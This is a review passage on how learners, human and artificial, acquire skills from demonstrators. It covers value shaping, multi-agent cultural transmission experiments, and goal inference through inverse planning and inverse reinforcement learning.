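The last term is 1 for the action the demonstrator took and 0 for the others. Suppose a boy is equally likely to try either of two jars and sees a woman choose the left one. With equal weights, his chance of choosing that jar rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. His estimates of how good the jars are do not change, so if she leaves and he learns nothing else, his chance returns to 0.5.

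The second rule, value shaping, changes those estimates. If Q is the value that the learner gives to an action in a situation, seeing the demonstrator take that action adds a bonus κ:

Q ← Q + κ

The learner then chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), where β is its sensitivity to differences in the value Q. If the two jars start with equal values, a learner with a sensitivity of 1 that adds a bonus of 2 to the left jar will choose that jar with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. The bonus remains after the woman leaves, until the boy's own experience corrects it. Neither rule uses information about why she chose that jar.

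People seem to use something like value shaping, at least in simple tasks. In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020), participants repeatedly chose between two symbols that won or lost them a point. Sometimes they saw another player's choice, but not whether that player won. A computer actually generated these choices, picking the better symbol 80% of the time for a skilled player and 20% for an unskilled one.

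Najar and colleagues compared both rules with a third model, which infers the other player's preferences by inverse reinforcement learning. In two experiments with 24 and 44 people, value shaping best explained the choices of those who watched a skilled player, and a third experiment with 302 people gave the same overall result. Decision biasing failed to explain their choices because a demonstration's influence lasted beyond the next choice. Participants largely ignored the unskilled player, which Najar and colleagues could explain by how often that player's choices agreed with what the participants had learned for themselves.

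Mindreading could help little in this task, though, because with only two symbols, knowing the other player's preferences gives an observer hardly more information than counting that player's choices. *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* calls for more research on how the two rules compare and on their effects in groups.

### Following an expert around a grid

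Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, tested both rules in a setting where a learner has more to find out. Their simulated learners searched for rewards in a 10 by 10 grid made of four smaller squares, each with its own walls and one place for a reward. Rotating and rearranging the squares gave 6,144 possible layouts. The four places held rewards of 0, 25, 50 and 75 in random order, with some noise added whenever a learner collected one.

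A learner started near the centre of a grid and moved one cell at a time. It lost 1 point for every move that brought no reward. An episode ended when the learner found a positive reward or after 40 moves, and each simulation lasted 20 episodes. In the first ten episodes, some learners could watch an expert that had practised in the same grid for 120 episodes. Keßler and colleagues then removed the expert, and all the learners completed the last ten episodes alone.

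Three of the six kinds of learner were model-free and stored only a value for each move in each cell. The other three were model-based, and also kept a map of where each move led, which they used to rehearse moves in simulation between real ones. In each group, one kind learned alone, one used decision biasing and one used value shaping. When following the expert, decision-biasing learners chose the move that would bring them closest to where they had last seen it, rather than copying its exact moves. Model-free learners ignored walls when estimating this distance, while model-based learners used their maps.

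Keßler and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in each of three experiments. In the first, the only change in the second half was that the expert was gone. In the second, two of the rewards also swapped places, and in the third, the starting points moved one cell towards the corners.

| Learner | With the expert | Expert gone | Two rewards swapped | Starting points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, model-free | No expert to watch | Worse than model-based alone | No initial drop | Little affected |
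| Alone, model-based | No expert to watch | Better than model-free alone | Dropped, then recovered | Little affected |
| Decision biasing, model-free | Better than any lone learner | Fell below the lone model-free learner | Largest drop | Collapsed again |
| Decision biasing, model-based | Better than any lone learner | Kept improving and overtook value shaping | Dropped, then recovered | No initial dip |
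| Value shaping, model-free | As good as the expert | Stayed level | Dropped at first | Small dip, then recovered |
| Value shaping, model-based | As good as the expert | Stayed level | Dropped, then recovered | Small dip, then recovered |

Value shaping still performed well because its bonuses remained in the learner's stored values. The bonuses also spread to earlier moves, because a learner adjusts the value of each move according to the best value available in the cell it reaches. If the expert's move from a cell has earned a bonus, moves leading to that cell become more attractive too, so a learner that has strayed from the expert's path can still find its way back. When the rewards swapped places, however, the old bonuses could lead the learner towards a poor reward.

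Decision biasing led the learner to good places without storing any preference for the moves that got it there. The learner updated its values from experience along the way, but it stayed close to the expert's routes and explored little else. Once the expert had gone, the model-free learner had poor values for much of the grid and no map for working out better ones. The model-based learner had similar training, but it could use its map to plan new routes. It even benefited from losing the expert, because it no longer had to compromise between following the expert and using what it knew.

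The collapse may be partly due to how Keßler and colleagues chose the learners' settings. They tuned the social learners for the ten episodes with the expert, and the lone learners for all 20. If a decision-biasing learner had also been tuned for the episodes after the expert left, it might have relied on the expert less. So a model-free learner can come to depend too heavily on following an expert, but it may not always do so.

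### A shared map without inference

Keßler and colleagues also compared each model-based learner's map, meaning its estimates of where each move leads, with the expert's. The maps of the two model-based social learners resembled the expert's more closely than the map of the one that learned alone, especially near the rewards. Values were also closer to the expert's in all the social learners except the model-free one with decision biasing.

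No learner had access to the expert's map or tried to reconstruct it. The expert's behaviour influenced where the learner went, and the learner then found out for itself what was there. They ended up with similar maps because they had explored the same corridors. Similarly, someone who follows a colleague to work every day learns the same streets without wondering what the colleague knows.

Similar knowledge in two agents is therefore weak evidence that one has inferred the other's mental states. Level 0 copying can also give a learner something more flexible than a habit. When the starting points moved, the model-based social learners still did clearly better than the model-based learner that had worked alone.

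Keßler and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why humans copy useless steps more than chimpanzees do. Copying closely is risky for a learner that cannot replan, but less so for one that can later work out which steps matter. The suggestion is speculative because there has been little research on how much chimpanzees plan in this way.

The simulations show that a learner can acquire knowledge similar to an expert's without inferring what the expert knows. They cannot show whether inference would have helped, because none of the six learners inferred the expert's goals or beliefs. A learner that did might have needed fewer episodes, or it might have used a lot of computation to reach the same result.

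The walls also stayed in place throughout each simulation, so changing the rewards or starting points tests whether a learner can use its map in a new way, but not whether it can update the map when a corridor closes. Keßler and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and another, that the expert never adjusted its behaviour to teach anyone.

Another limit of the set-up is that the learner and the expert wanted the same thing. A reward of 75 was worth 75 to both, so following the expert was nearly always a good idea. If the expert had preferred the smallest reward, decision biasing would have led the learner to it repeatedly, and value shaping would have added bonuses to every step of the route. The learner would have had to discover the mistake through its own experience. A kitchen robot would make the same mistake if it gave its owner olives because it had seen a guest reach for them. To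 avoid this, the robot needs some record of what each person wants.

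## Can artificial agents pass on skills without a theory of mind?

Keßler and colleagues gave each of their social learners a built-in rule for using the expert. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) found that agents without such a rule, which learn only from their own rewards, usually don't discover that experts are worth watching, and worked out why.

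### Why ordinary learners ignored the experts

The agents moved around a 13 by 13 grid containing three goal tiles that looked identical. An agent earned 1 point for the first tile it reached and 1 for each later tile it reached in a hidden order, but lost 1.5 for each wrong tile. The learner shared the grid with experts, which collected their own points and had no incentive to teach. It could see them only when they were within its field of view. An agent's colour shifted from red to blue as it earned points, so the learner could see which agents were doing well.

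Learners trained with a standard model-free method stopped after one tile in every run, although there were experts to follow. To explain this, Ndousse and colleagues imagine an expert that uses a key to open a door with a reward behind it. The door closes before the learner can get through. The training method goes back over the learner's own actions and adjusts its policy roughly like this:

change in policy = sum over all steps of (direction that makes the action more likely) × (reward that followed)

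If the learner received no reward in that episode, every term is zero, so its policy stays the same even though it has seen how to open the door.

Ndousse and colleagues therefore gave the network a second task, predicting its next view from its current view and its own action. An opening door is hard to predict, so it produces an error, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce that error even when there is no reward. Both tasks use the same layers for processing the view, so what the network learns about doors by predicting them is also available when it chooses actions. Experts also appear in the view, so predicting the next view accurately requires predicting where they will go.

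With the extra prediction task, the learners outscored the experts in most of the five runs. They waited while an expert tried tiles and took the penalties, then followed the expert once it had found the order. Learners that had the prediction task but no experts never got beyond the first tile.

Ndousse and colleagues say that their agents do not explicitly model other agents, though the prediction task requires them to model the experts' policies implicitly. But a learner can predict what an expert will do without representing why the expert does it. Even predicting the experts' movements may not have been necessary. In another set of runs, learners had to reproduce their current view instead, which involves no prediction, and they still outscored the experts in four runs out of five. Predicting the next view gave better results overall, but much of the benefit may have come simply from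 representing the expert as part of the scene.

The learners could also use experts they had never met. Ndousse and colleagues moved them to a game with four tiles and to two larger grids where walls hid a single goal, each with new experts. The learners did better there than agents that had trained alone or had learned to copy the original experts' recorded actions.

Ndousse and colleagues' agents could come to depend on the expert, like Keßler and colleagues' decision-biasing learners. After about 500,000 episodes, one agent followed experts well but hardly explored when it was alone. The researchers then changed its training so that it was alone in 75% of episodes. It eventually did better alone than agents that had never had an expert.

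### DeepMind's navigation agents

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) made a much harder version of this game in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*. Their agents move through a simulated 3D landscape with hills and obstacles, and earn points by visiting coloured spheres in a hidden, repeating order that works in both directions. They lose a point for visiting a wrong sphere. With n spheres, a random guess at the order is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. The expert is a scripted bot that knows the order.

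An agent could do well in a familiar landscape just by memorizing a route during training. Bhoopchand and colleagues therefore test agents in new landscapes, with their networks fixed, and compare three scores. A_full is the agent's score when the expert stays for the whole episode, A_half its score when the expert leaves halfway, and A_solo its score when the expert never appears. E is the expert's own score. The measure of cultural transmission is:

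CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that follows the expert perfectly but remembers nothing scores 20 if the expert stays throughout, 10 if the expert leaves halfway and 0 alone, so its CT is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. If the agent also remembers the order, it still scores 20 when the expert leaves halfway, and its CT is 1. An agent that always scores 20 without help has a CT of 0, because it learned nothing from the expert.

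The training method has four main ingredients besides the expert. One is a memory, which carries information from one moment to the next. Another is expert dropout, in which the expert bot vanishes and reappears at random, so the agent benefits from remembering what it saw.

The third is the attention loss, an extra task like the one that Ndousse and colleagues used. The network has to work out from its memory where the other player is, relative to itself. Bhoopchand and colleagues introduce this task by saying that agents need to notice other players with abilities and intentions similar to their own, but the task itself is only about position. Their earlier preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports that agents did best when they had to give the expert's present position rather than a past or future one. So it seems to have been more useful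 to know where the expert was than to anticipate where it was going. (They did not test predictions a single step ahead, because players hardly move in one step.)

The last ingredient is automatic domain randomization, which widens the range of landscapes, obstacles and bot speeds in training when CT rises above 0.85 and narrows it when CT falls below 0.75. Without it, an agent in a small, flat world with four spheres eventually stopped needing the expert. The agent first learned to follow, which took its CT to 0.75, and then to remember, which took it close to 1. After that, CT fell towards 0 while the score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the correct order by experiment. It also became more efficient than the bot. Agents that never had an expert did not learn to experiment like this.

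To find out which ingredients mattered, Bhoopchand and colleagues removed them and trained each version ten times.

| What they removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The expert, and with it dropout and the attention loss | Score and CT of 0; the agent learned to avoid the spheres |
| Memory | Score and CT of 0 |
| The attention loss | Score and CT of 0; the agent treated the expert as background noise |
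| Expert dropout | The agent followed the expert but did not remember the order |
| Gradual adjustment of the worlds' difficulty | Much lower score and CT in complex worlds |

### Learning from a human and remembering the route

The agents trained with bots in computer-generated worlds, without any human data. For the tests, a member of the research team who knew the right order played each task alone, and the program replayed the recording as the expert. According to the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, the best agent reached a CT of 0.85 in open landscapes with four spheres, and less with five. Those landscapes were larger than any it had trained in. The agent could therefore learn from human behaviour without having seen any in training. But the recording couldn't respond to the agent, so it couldn't teach. Bhoopchand and colleagues also acknowledge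 that tests with one player cannot show how well the agent would learn from people in general.

The agents also remembered what they had seen for longer than their training required. In one test, the expert was present for the first 900 steps and absent for the next 8,100. The agent kept scoring well for several 900-step stretches after the expert left, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps.

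Every order works in both directions, so Bhoopchand and colleagues could also run a version of the two-action test for imitation. In 1,000 trials, the expert went round the spheres in one direction or the other, and every complete round the agent made was in the direction it had seen. An agent that had only become more active in the expert's presence would have gone the other way about half the time.

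The agent also copied bad demonstrations. When the bot visited spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept repeating the mistake after the bot had left. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to the agent's training, which included only near-perfect experts. The agent had never needed to judge whether an expert was mistaken.

### What the neurons represent

Bhoopchand and colleagues also ran the trained agent for 200 episodes and trained a classifier to detect, from the 512 units of the agent's memory alone, whether the expert was present. The classifier relied mostly on very few units, which Bhoopchand and colleagues named social neurons. The activity of these units changed sharply when the expert vanished. An agent trained without the attention loss had no such neurons.

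Another unit, the "goal neuron", became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, regardless of whether the expert was there or the agent had earned a point. Despite its name, it appears to track the agent's own location rather than the expert's goals.

Bhoopchand and colleagues think the social neuron captures the notion of agency, but the evidence supports a more modest claim. The classifier only had to detect whether another player was present, and the agent's sensors already label other players as a separate kind of object. A unit that signals the presence of a useful moving landmark would pass the same test, and that requires only level 0, where the other agent is just a cue.

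The analysis also does not show that the agent uses these units. The researchers replaced the units' values with random ones and measured how well the classifier performed, but they did not alter the values in a running agent to see whether it would stop following the expert.

The agent may represent more than this analysis could detect. For instance, it could have a variable for the sphere the expert is heading towards, which would be close to level 1. Bhoopchand and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it remembers a path along the ground or the order of the spheres, and suggest moving the spheres when the expert leaves. An agent that still visited them in the right order would have learned a sequence of outcomes rather than a path. A further experiment, more like Meltzoff's, would be needed to show that the agent treats those outcomes as the expert's goals. The expert bot could set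 off towards a sphere, run into an obstacle and vanish before it arrived. If the agent then went to the sphere instead of the obstacle, it would have gone beyond the behaviour it saw.

Bhoopchand and colleagues do not claim that their agents have a theory of mind. They note that humans also imitate at the level of beliefs, desires and intentions, and say it "remains an open question" whether this kind of training can produce that ability in artificial agents. The 2022 preprint took the same position.

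### Improvement over generations

Cumulative culture requires each generation to improve on the skills it copies from earlier ones. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, tested whether artificial agents can do this. Each new agent learned alongside a fixed copy of the best agent from the previous generation. It could watch the older agent but had no access to its network, and it received no reward for copying. The chance of seeing the older agent fell steadily to zero, so each new agent had to finish alone. Its behaviour then became the demonstration for the next generation.

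The experiments used two kinds of inheritance. In one, all generations shared a network that had already learned how to learn, and new knowledge built up only in its short-term memory. In the other, each generation trained a new network from scratch while watching the previous generation.

The last generation had to outscore a single agent with as much experience as all the generations together. If G generations each had T steps of experience, the single agent had G × T. This is a reasonable test of whether a culture has exceeded what an individual could learn alone, though only for one training method.

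The generations passed the test on several tasks. In one, agents had to guess the next digit in a hidden sequence. When each generation trained a new network, the agents needed only one round of inheritance to beat an agent that had trained alone for the length of five generations. In another task, agents had to visit goals in a hidden order on a 7 by 7 grid, and they also beat an agent with the same total experience. In a third, agents had to visit a set of cities whose positions they could not fully see, and their routes became shorter from one generation to the next. The comparison on this third task is less convincing when knowledge built up only in memory, because the lone agent meant for long episodes failed to learn, so the generations could be compared only with one trained on short episodes.

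Some of the advantage comes from each new generation starting afresh, since a network that trains for a long time can get stuck with what it learned early on. Cook and colleagues tested this by resetting the last two layers of a lone agent's network, which also improved its score. Inheritance and resetting together worked better than either alone, so watching the previous generation also helped.

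Cook and colleagues added no attention loss or prediction task. Their agents learned from one another only because it increased their rewards. Bhoopchand and colleagues had suspected that the attention loss might be unnecessary in a simple enough world, and the worlds Cook and colleagues used were much simpler than theirs.

The agents did need suitable teachers at first. Before inheritance through memory could begin, they learned how to learn from an "oracle" that had access to the hidden answer but was designed to make errors. Agents relied on the oracle and explored too little if it was too accurate, and later generations improved less, but if it was too erratic, they did not learn to learn from others at all.

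The set-up also made one part of cultural learning easy, because in the main experiments the program picked the best agent of each generation for the next to watch. People have to decide for themselves whom to copy, and Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson suggested that theory of mind may have helped human culture to accumulate by helping people make this choice. Cook and colleagues' results show that improvements can build up without any built-in ability to model minds, provided that the learners don't have to find the right teacher themselves.

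### Populations of agents in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has studied larger groups, but mostly to find out how a culture arises and lasts rather than whether its members need to attribute mental states. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), populations of neural networks develop shared ways of communicating without training on human language. Each agent learns separately and can both send and receive messages. A convention might arise because agents repeat messages that have worked before or because they represent what their listeners know, and its emergence alone does not show which.

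*TerraLingua* (2026) describes societies of agents built on language models. They produced artifacts, extended those that earlier agents had left, and formed norms and institutions. This happened when pressure from the environment, limits on the agents' abilities and shared artifacts reinforced one another, and societies without the right conditions collapsed or stopped developing. Intelligence and creativity alone were not enough. But language models learn from human text, so these agents may have attributed mental states from the start. A society of them cannot show that culture accumulates without that ability. (Agents that teach one another by chat raise the further question of how they understand one another's messages.)

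In a simpler kind of model, strategies can spread without any agent representing a mental state. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) includes one in which each member of a generation first learns alone, then chooses a teacher based on how much reward the teacher earned, and acquires the teacher's strategy with a fixed probability. Those who succeed give ten demonstrations to the next generation. However, the fixed probability stands in for the whole process of learning from a demonstration, which is where mindreading would be most likely to help.

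*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) comes closer to isolating attribution, although it studies people. It compares human decisions about when to watch others with the predictions of four models. The full model reasons about other agents' goals and beliefs and weighs the cost of watching against the cost of exploring. A second model weighs the costs but ignores mental states, a third reasons about mental states but ignores the costs, and the last watches others indiscriminately. For two agents that people could watch, the full model's predictions correlated with human choices at 0.90 and 0.93, compared with 0.61 and 0.36 for the model that ignores only mental states.

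People therefore seem to use what they know about others' minds to decide when watching is worthwhile. That doesn't show how much worse an artificial agent would learn without this ability. Measuring that would require comparing two populations of agents that differ only in whether they have it.

### What the results mean for exclusion

In *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?* (2022), Joel Leibo, Raphael Köster and colleagues at DeepMind argue that designers need to build in very little. In the right environment, they say, agents can learn by trial and error, without explicit deliberation, both to copy actions for their results and to copy rituals. The navigation agents are good evidence for the first kind of copying, since they learned to reproduce a route that earned them points. Rituals could work in a similar way, though none of the navigation experiments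 tested this. If people scold a boy who opens a jar without first tapping the table, he may learn to tap without thinking about what they expect of him.

An agent that doesn't deliberate could still represent goals implicitly, so imitating without deliberation doesn't rule out attributing mental states. And "very little" can still be essential, as the attention loss was for the navigation agents.

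With those qualifications, the results weaken the claim that a learner must attribute mental states to acquire skills from others in real time. The agents had no component for modelling minds, and the analysis of their neurons found nothing above level 0, yet they learned a new route from a single demonstration and remembered it. Leaving out such a component therefore did little to hinder their learning, at least in a game where the expert shared the learner's goal and its movements showed all its useful knowledge.

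If designers had imposed a stricter ban and kept the navigation agents from representing other players at all, the agents would probably have failed completely, as they did without the attention loss. A workable rule would have to let a machine track where people are and what they do, and forbid it only from representing what they want or believe.

Such a rule might be hard to enforce through training, because these agents learned to track others when doing so increased their reward. Ndousse and colleagues' learners did not learn to rely on experts when wrong tiles carried no penalty. Bhoopchand and colleagues also prove that an agent cannot learn cultural transmission from rewards if it can see everything relevant, stores a separate value for every situation, and gets the same rewards whatever the expert does. In that case, the expert's behaviour gives the agent no information it doesn't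 already have. Agents learn from others whose behaviour reveals something the agents cannot see. If that hidden thing were an expert's preference or mistaken belief, the same training pressure could lead agents to represent it too.

The navigation agents seem to both strengthen and weaken the case for Kumar and Garrabrant's suggestion of training in generated worlds. These agents trained in such worlds and could still learn from a human, so a machine trained without human data may still be able to learn from people later. But their tendency to track other agents also carried over to the human, even if they learned only a route from that person.

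Bad demonstrations make the choice harder. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training agents with a wider range of experts, including unreliable ones and ones with different objectives, so that the agents learn whom to copy and when to explore for themselves. An agent that represented what each expert wanted could tell which demonstrations were useful to it, so this remedy for blind copying might produce the theory of mind that exclusion is supposed to prevent. It might not if agents could rely on a simpler signal. Ndousse and colleagues' learners could see from an expert's colour how well it was doing, and could learn to stop following an agent that led them to poor rewards.

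## What does a machine gain by inferring the demonstrator's goal?

DeepMind's navigation agents copied an expert even when the expert was wrong. A learner that works out what a demonstrator is trying to do can instead find its own way to the same result, or use what it has learned to reach a different one.

### Planning in reverse

A planner starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning starts from the actions and works out which goal would explain them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as a model of how people understand one another. The observer assumes that the other person plans more or less rationally, then applies Bayes' rule:

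P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term, the prior, is how likely the goal seemed before the action. The middle term is how likely someone with that goal is to act this way, which the observer works out by planning as if the goal were its own.

Suppose a woman is crossing a tiled kitchen floor and can step forward or left at each tile. The olives are six tiles straight ahead, and the jam is three tiles ahead and three to the left. She prefers short routes but sometimes strays, so a robot assumes that she chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(−steps remaining after the move). If she wants the olives, a step forward leaves her two steps closer than a step left would, so the probability that she steps forward is e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. If she wants the jam, both moves leave her equally close, so that probability is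 0.5.

The robot starts out thinking that the two goals are equally likely. She steps forward:

P(olives) = (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

Another step forward raises the probability to 0.76. A third raises it to 0.85, and a fourth, which would take her past the jam, raises it to 0.98. The robot can therefore predict the outcome fairly well before she touches a jar.

A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function, which gives the reward for every situation or action. This can capture more than a destination, for example that she wants the olives but would rather not walk on the wet part of the floor. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They described all the reward functions that would make a given policy optimal, and derived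 three algorithms for the problem. There are always many such functions, because doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged, and giving every situation the same reward makes every policy optimal.

*Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (Jara-Ettinger, 2019) reviews the idea that people predict what someone will do by running a reinforcement-learning model with the beliefs and desires they suppose she has. On this view, they infer her beliefs and desires from her actions by running the model in reverse.

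### A blocked path

If someone opens the dishwasher and its door blocks the way to the olives, a robot that has learned only "step forward from here" keeps driving into the door, while one that has inferred that the olives are the goal plans a route around it. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used inferred goals in this way to predict what an agent would do in new situations or when the constraints changed.

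Some of this advantage comes from having a map rather than from inference. A robot needs a map to plan a detour, but a copier can have one too, as Keßler and colleagues' model-based learners do. If the woman had walked all the way to the olives, a robot could have stored the place where she stopped and found another route to it without inferring anything. Inference helps most when the demonstrator hasn't reached her goal, because she slipped, someone interrupted her or she has taken only two steps. The infants who watched failed attempts in Meltzoff's study also never saw the goal reached.

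*No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies* (Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, 2025) directly compares copying and inferring agents in a simulated fishing game. Three boats catch three kinds of fish, but only one kind earns points at a time, and that kind changes occasionally. On each trial, two boats are available. The agents know which fish each boat tends to catch, but not which fish is valuable. They watch a mentor who does know and always picks the better available boat.

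Levy and colleagues ran 250 simulations of 150 trials for each combination of settings. One agent used Bayes' rule to infer which fish was valuable. Another copied by raising the value of each boat the mentor chose and lowering the value of the boat the mentor passed over. A third preferred the mentor's last choice.

The agent that inferred goals clearly outperformed the copier that built up values, but only when the valuable fish changed every five to ten trials. When it changed less often, the copier had time to learn the right choices, and when it changed more often, neither agent could keep up. Inference had its largest advantage over the agent that preferred the last choice when changes were rare. In both comparisons, inference helped more when each boat reliably caught the same fish.

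These simulations favoured inference in some ways, since the mentor never made a mistake and the agents already knew how the boats worked. Even so, agents that inferred the mentor's goal did better than copiers with a memory only in a fairly narrow range of conditions.

### A learner with different tastes

A boy asks a robot for jam. The jam is in one of two closed cupboards and the olives are in the other, but the robot doesn't know which is which. A woman who does know opens the left cupboard. If the robot copies her, it will open the left cupboard too.

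If the robot knows that she chooses olives over jam nine times out of ten, it can infer a 90% chance that the left cupboard holds the olives. It should open the right cupboard, where it will find jam 90% of the time, while the copier will find it only 10% of the time. If the robot knows nothing about her tastes, it can't learn anything about the cupboards from her choice. To use her choice, the robot must represent the preference as hers and keep it separate from the boy's. This is level 2 attribution, whereas level 1 was enough for the detour around the dishwasher.

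There is a simpler way to learn from people with different tastes. Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, asked people in groups of four to imagine they were scientists, each collecting a different salt from alien oceans. Any two people's reward maps had a correlation of about 0.6, so rich areas roughly coincided, but the best spot differed from person to person. Participants could see where the others had sampled and how much they had found.

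The model that best described their choices treats another person's result as a noisier version of one's own. As a made-up example, suppose a scientist's own sample has a noise variance of 1 and the model adds 3 for a colleague's sample, giving it a variance of 4. The colleague's sample then counts a quarter as much. If the scientist found 40 units of salt and the colleague found 80 in the same place, the scientist's estimate would be (40 + 0.25 × 80) / 1.25 = 48. Weighting the samples equally would give 60.

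In simulations of evolution, this strategy replaced decision biasing and value shaping regardless of the population's starting mix of strategies. Real participants relied on one another less than was optimal. When Witt and colleagues reduced the correlation to about 0.1, a model that ignores other people best described participants' choices.

People can therefore adjust to differences in taste by giving less weight to others' results, and a machine could do the same without a record of what anyone wants. But the participants saw the others' results, so they did not have to infer them. The model also applied the same discount to everyone, so it could not give more weight to the person with the most similar tastes.

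### The cost of considering every goal

To infer a goal, the robot has to solve a separate planning problem for each possible goal, working out what someone with that goal would do. This is easy with two jars, but much harder if the robot also has to consider what the woman believes.

Suppose someone swaps the jars while she is out, and she then walks to the cupboard that now holds the jam. A robot that infers only rewards will conclude that she wants jam. To work out that she wants olives and is mistaken about where they are, it has to account for what she has seen. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that does this by jointly inferring what people want, believe and perceive from how they move around.

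If she might believe each of five jars to be in any of four cupboards, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sets of beliefs. With five possible goals, that makes 5,120 cases to plan for. Practical systems can avoid checking every case, but Keßler and colleagues still describe such inference as intractable in many settings, which is one reason they studied learners that don't use it.

Taylor-Davies and Lucas (2023), in *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation*, suggest treating this as a question of how much information to store about each agent, given how much it will help decide whom to learn from. A kitchen robot might keep a detailed record of its owner's tastes but only a rough one of a guest's.

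### What someone wants and how well she plans

Inference has another limit that more computing power would not remove. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person's behaviour, which is all an observer sees, into two hidden parts: the reward function and the planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases.

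Suppose the woman eats olives late every night and wakes up thirsty. The table shows two explanations, with made-up numbers.

| Explanation | Pleasure tonight | Thirst tomorrow | Weight she gives to tomorrow | Total that guides her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She hardly minds thirst and plans well | +2 | −1 | 1 | 2 − 1 = +1 |
| She hates thirst but is short-sighted | +2 | −3 | 0.3 | 2 − 0.9 = +1.1 |

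Both totals are positive, so she eats the olives in either case. But if she is short-sighted, eating them actually leaves her worse off, at 2 − 3 = −1. A robot meant to help her should leave the jar within reach if she plans well and perhaps put it away if she doesn't.

Watching her in more situations could help to decide between these two explanations, but it wouldn't solve the problem. If she asks the robot every morning to lock the jar away, she is probably short-sighted, but someone could still insist that she plans well and simply likes locked jars. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner could produce the same policy whatever the reward.

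Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve it either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and they give three absurd explanations that score very well:

- She wants nothing and acts out a fixed routine.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and always takes the immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always makes the worst immediate choice.

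Each of these takes little more than a description of her behaviour. An explanation that people would find reasonable has to include much more, such as how strongly each bias affects her. Even if an algorithm finds a reasonable explanation, reversing both the reward function and the planner gives another of about the same complexity, in which she wants the opposite and acts against what she wants.

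If a robot concludes that the demonstrator wants to do exactly what she does, it has inferred a reward function but learned no more than it would from behavioural cloning. This reward function gives it no reason to go around an open dishwasher. The advantage of inferring goals therefore depends on what the robot assumes about how people plan.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". They argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and when others are irrational. In the kitchen example, the robot assumed that the woman takes short routes apart from occasional random mistakes. That assumption is probably good enough for predicting which cupboard she will walk to, but it is less suitable for inferring what she wants to eat at midnight, when her mistakes may all go in the same direction.

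This result concerns what an observer can learn without such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that inverse reinforcement learning can work well on many well-specified problems. But a designer who wants a machine to learn human preferences has to supply some of the assumptions, because the machine cannot infer them from behaviour alone.

### When people copy and when they infer

People can copy a demonstrator's behavior or infer the goal behind it. Wu, Vélez and Cushman (2022), in *Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning*, distinguish copying someone's policy, inferring which actions that person values, and inferring the beliefs and rewards behind those values. Deeper inference takes more computation, but the learner can use the result in more situations.

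If people weigh the effort of inference against its benefit, they should infer more when more is at stake. Levy and colleagues tested this with 226 people, who played the fishing game with a simulated mentor for 136 trials. On "festival days", the valuable fish earned ten times as much.

Each block of trials began with a sequence designed to distinguish copying from inference. The mentor first chose a boat with a 20% chance of catching the valuable fish over one with no chance. The mentor then chose a boat with an 80% chance over one with none, and finally the 20% boat again when the 80% boat was unavailable. Participants then chose between the 20% and 80% boats. The copying models favour the 20% boat, because the mentor chose it more often and most recently. A participant who has worked out which fish is valuable should choose the 80% boat.

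Participants made the choice that fits inferring the mentor's goal 62% of the time, and higher stakes made no detectable difference. Their behaviour best fitted a mixture of inferring the goal and repeating the mentor's last choice. Levy and colleagues think it plausible that inference was too easy in this game for avoiding it to save much effort. The game had only three possible goals, and participants knew which boat caught which fish.

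Inference should be more useful when learners cannot see whether others are succeeding. In *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable*, Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues (2022) had 682 people search a virtual field, alone or in groups of up to six, for a hidden, drifting circle. People earned points while they were inside it. They could see one another move but saw only their own scores.

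In the second half of the game, people playing alone had an average score of 0.17, where 1 would mean being in the circle all the time. Those in groups of six averaged 0.23. Hawkins and colleagues compared these results with simulated groups:

| Simulated strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ignore the others | About 0.15 at every group size |
| Move towards the centre of the group | Below 0.20 in groups of up to six |
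| Copy a random member | Below 0.20 in groups of up to six |
| Infer who is scoring, and go there | Above 0.20 in groups of only three |

Only the inferring strategy improved enough with group size to match people's results. In a smaller experiment with 28 people and four bots, participants preferred to move towards bots that had stopped, but only when they themselves were not scoring.

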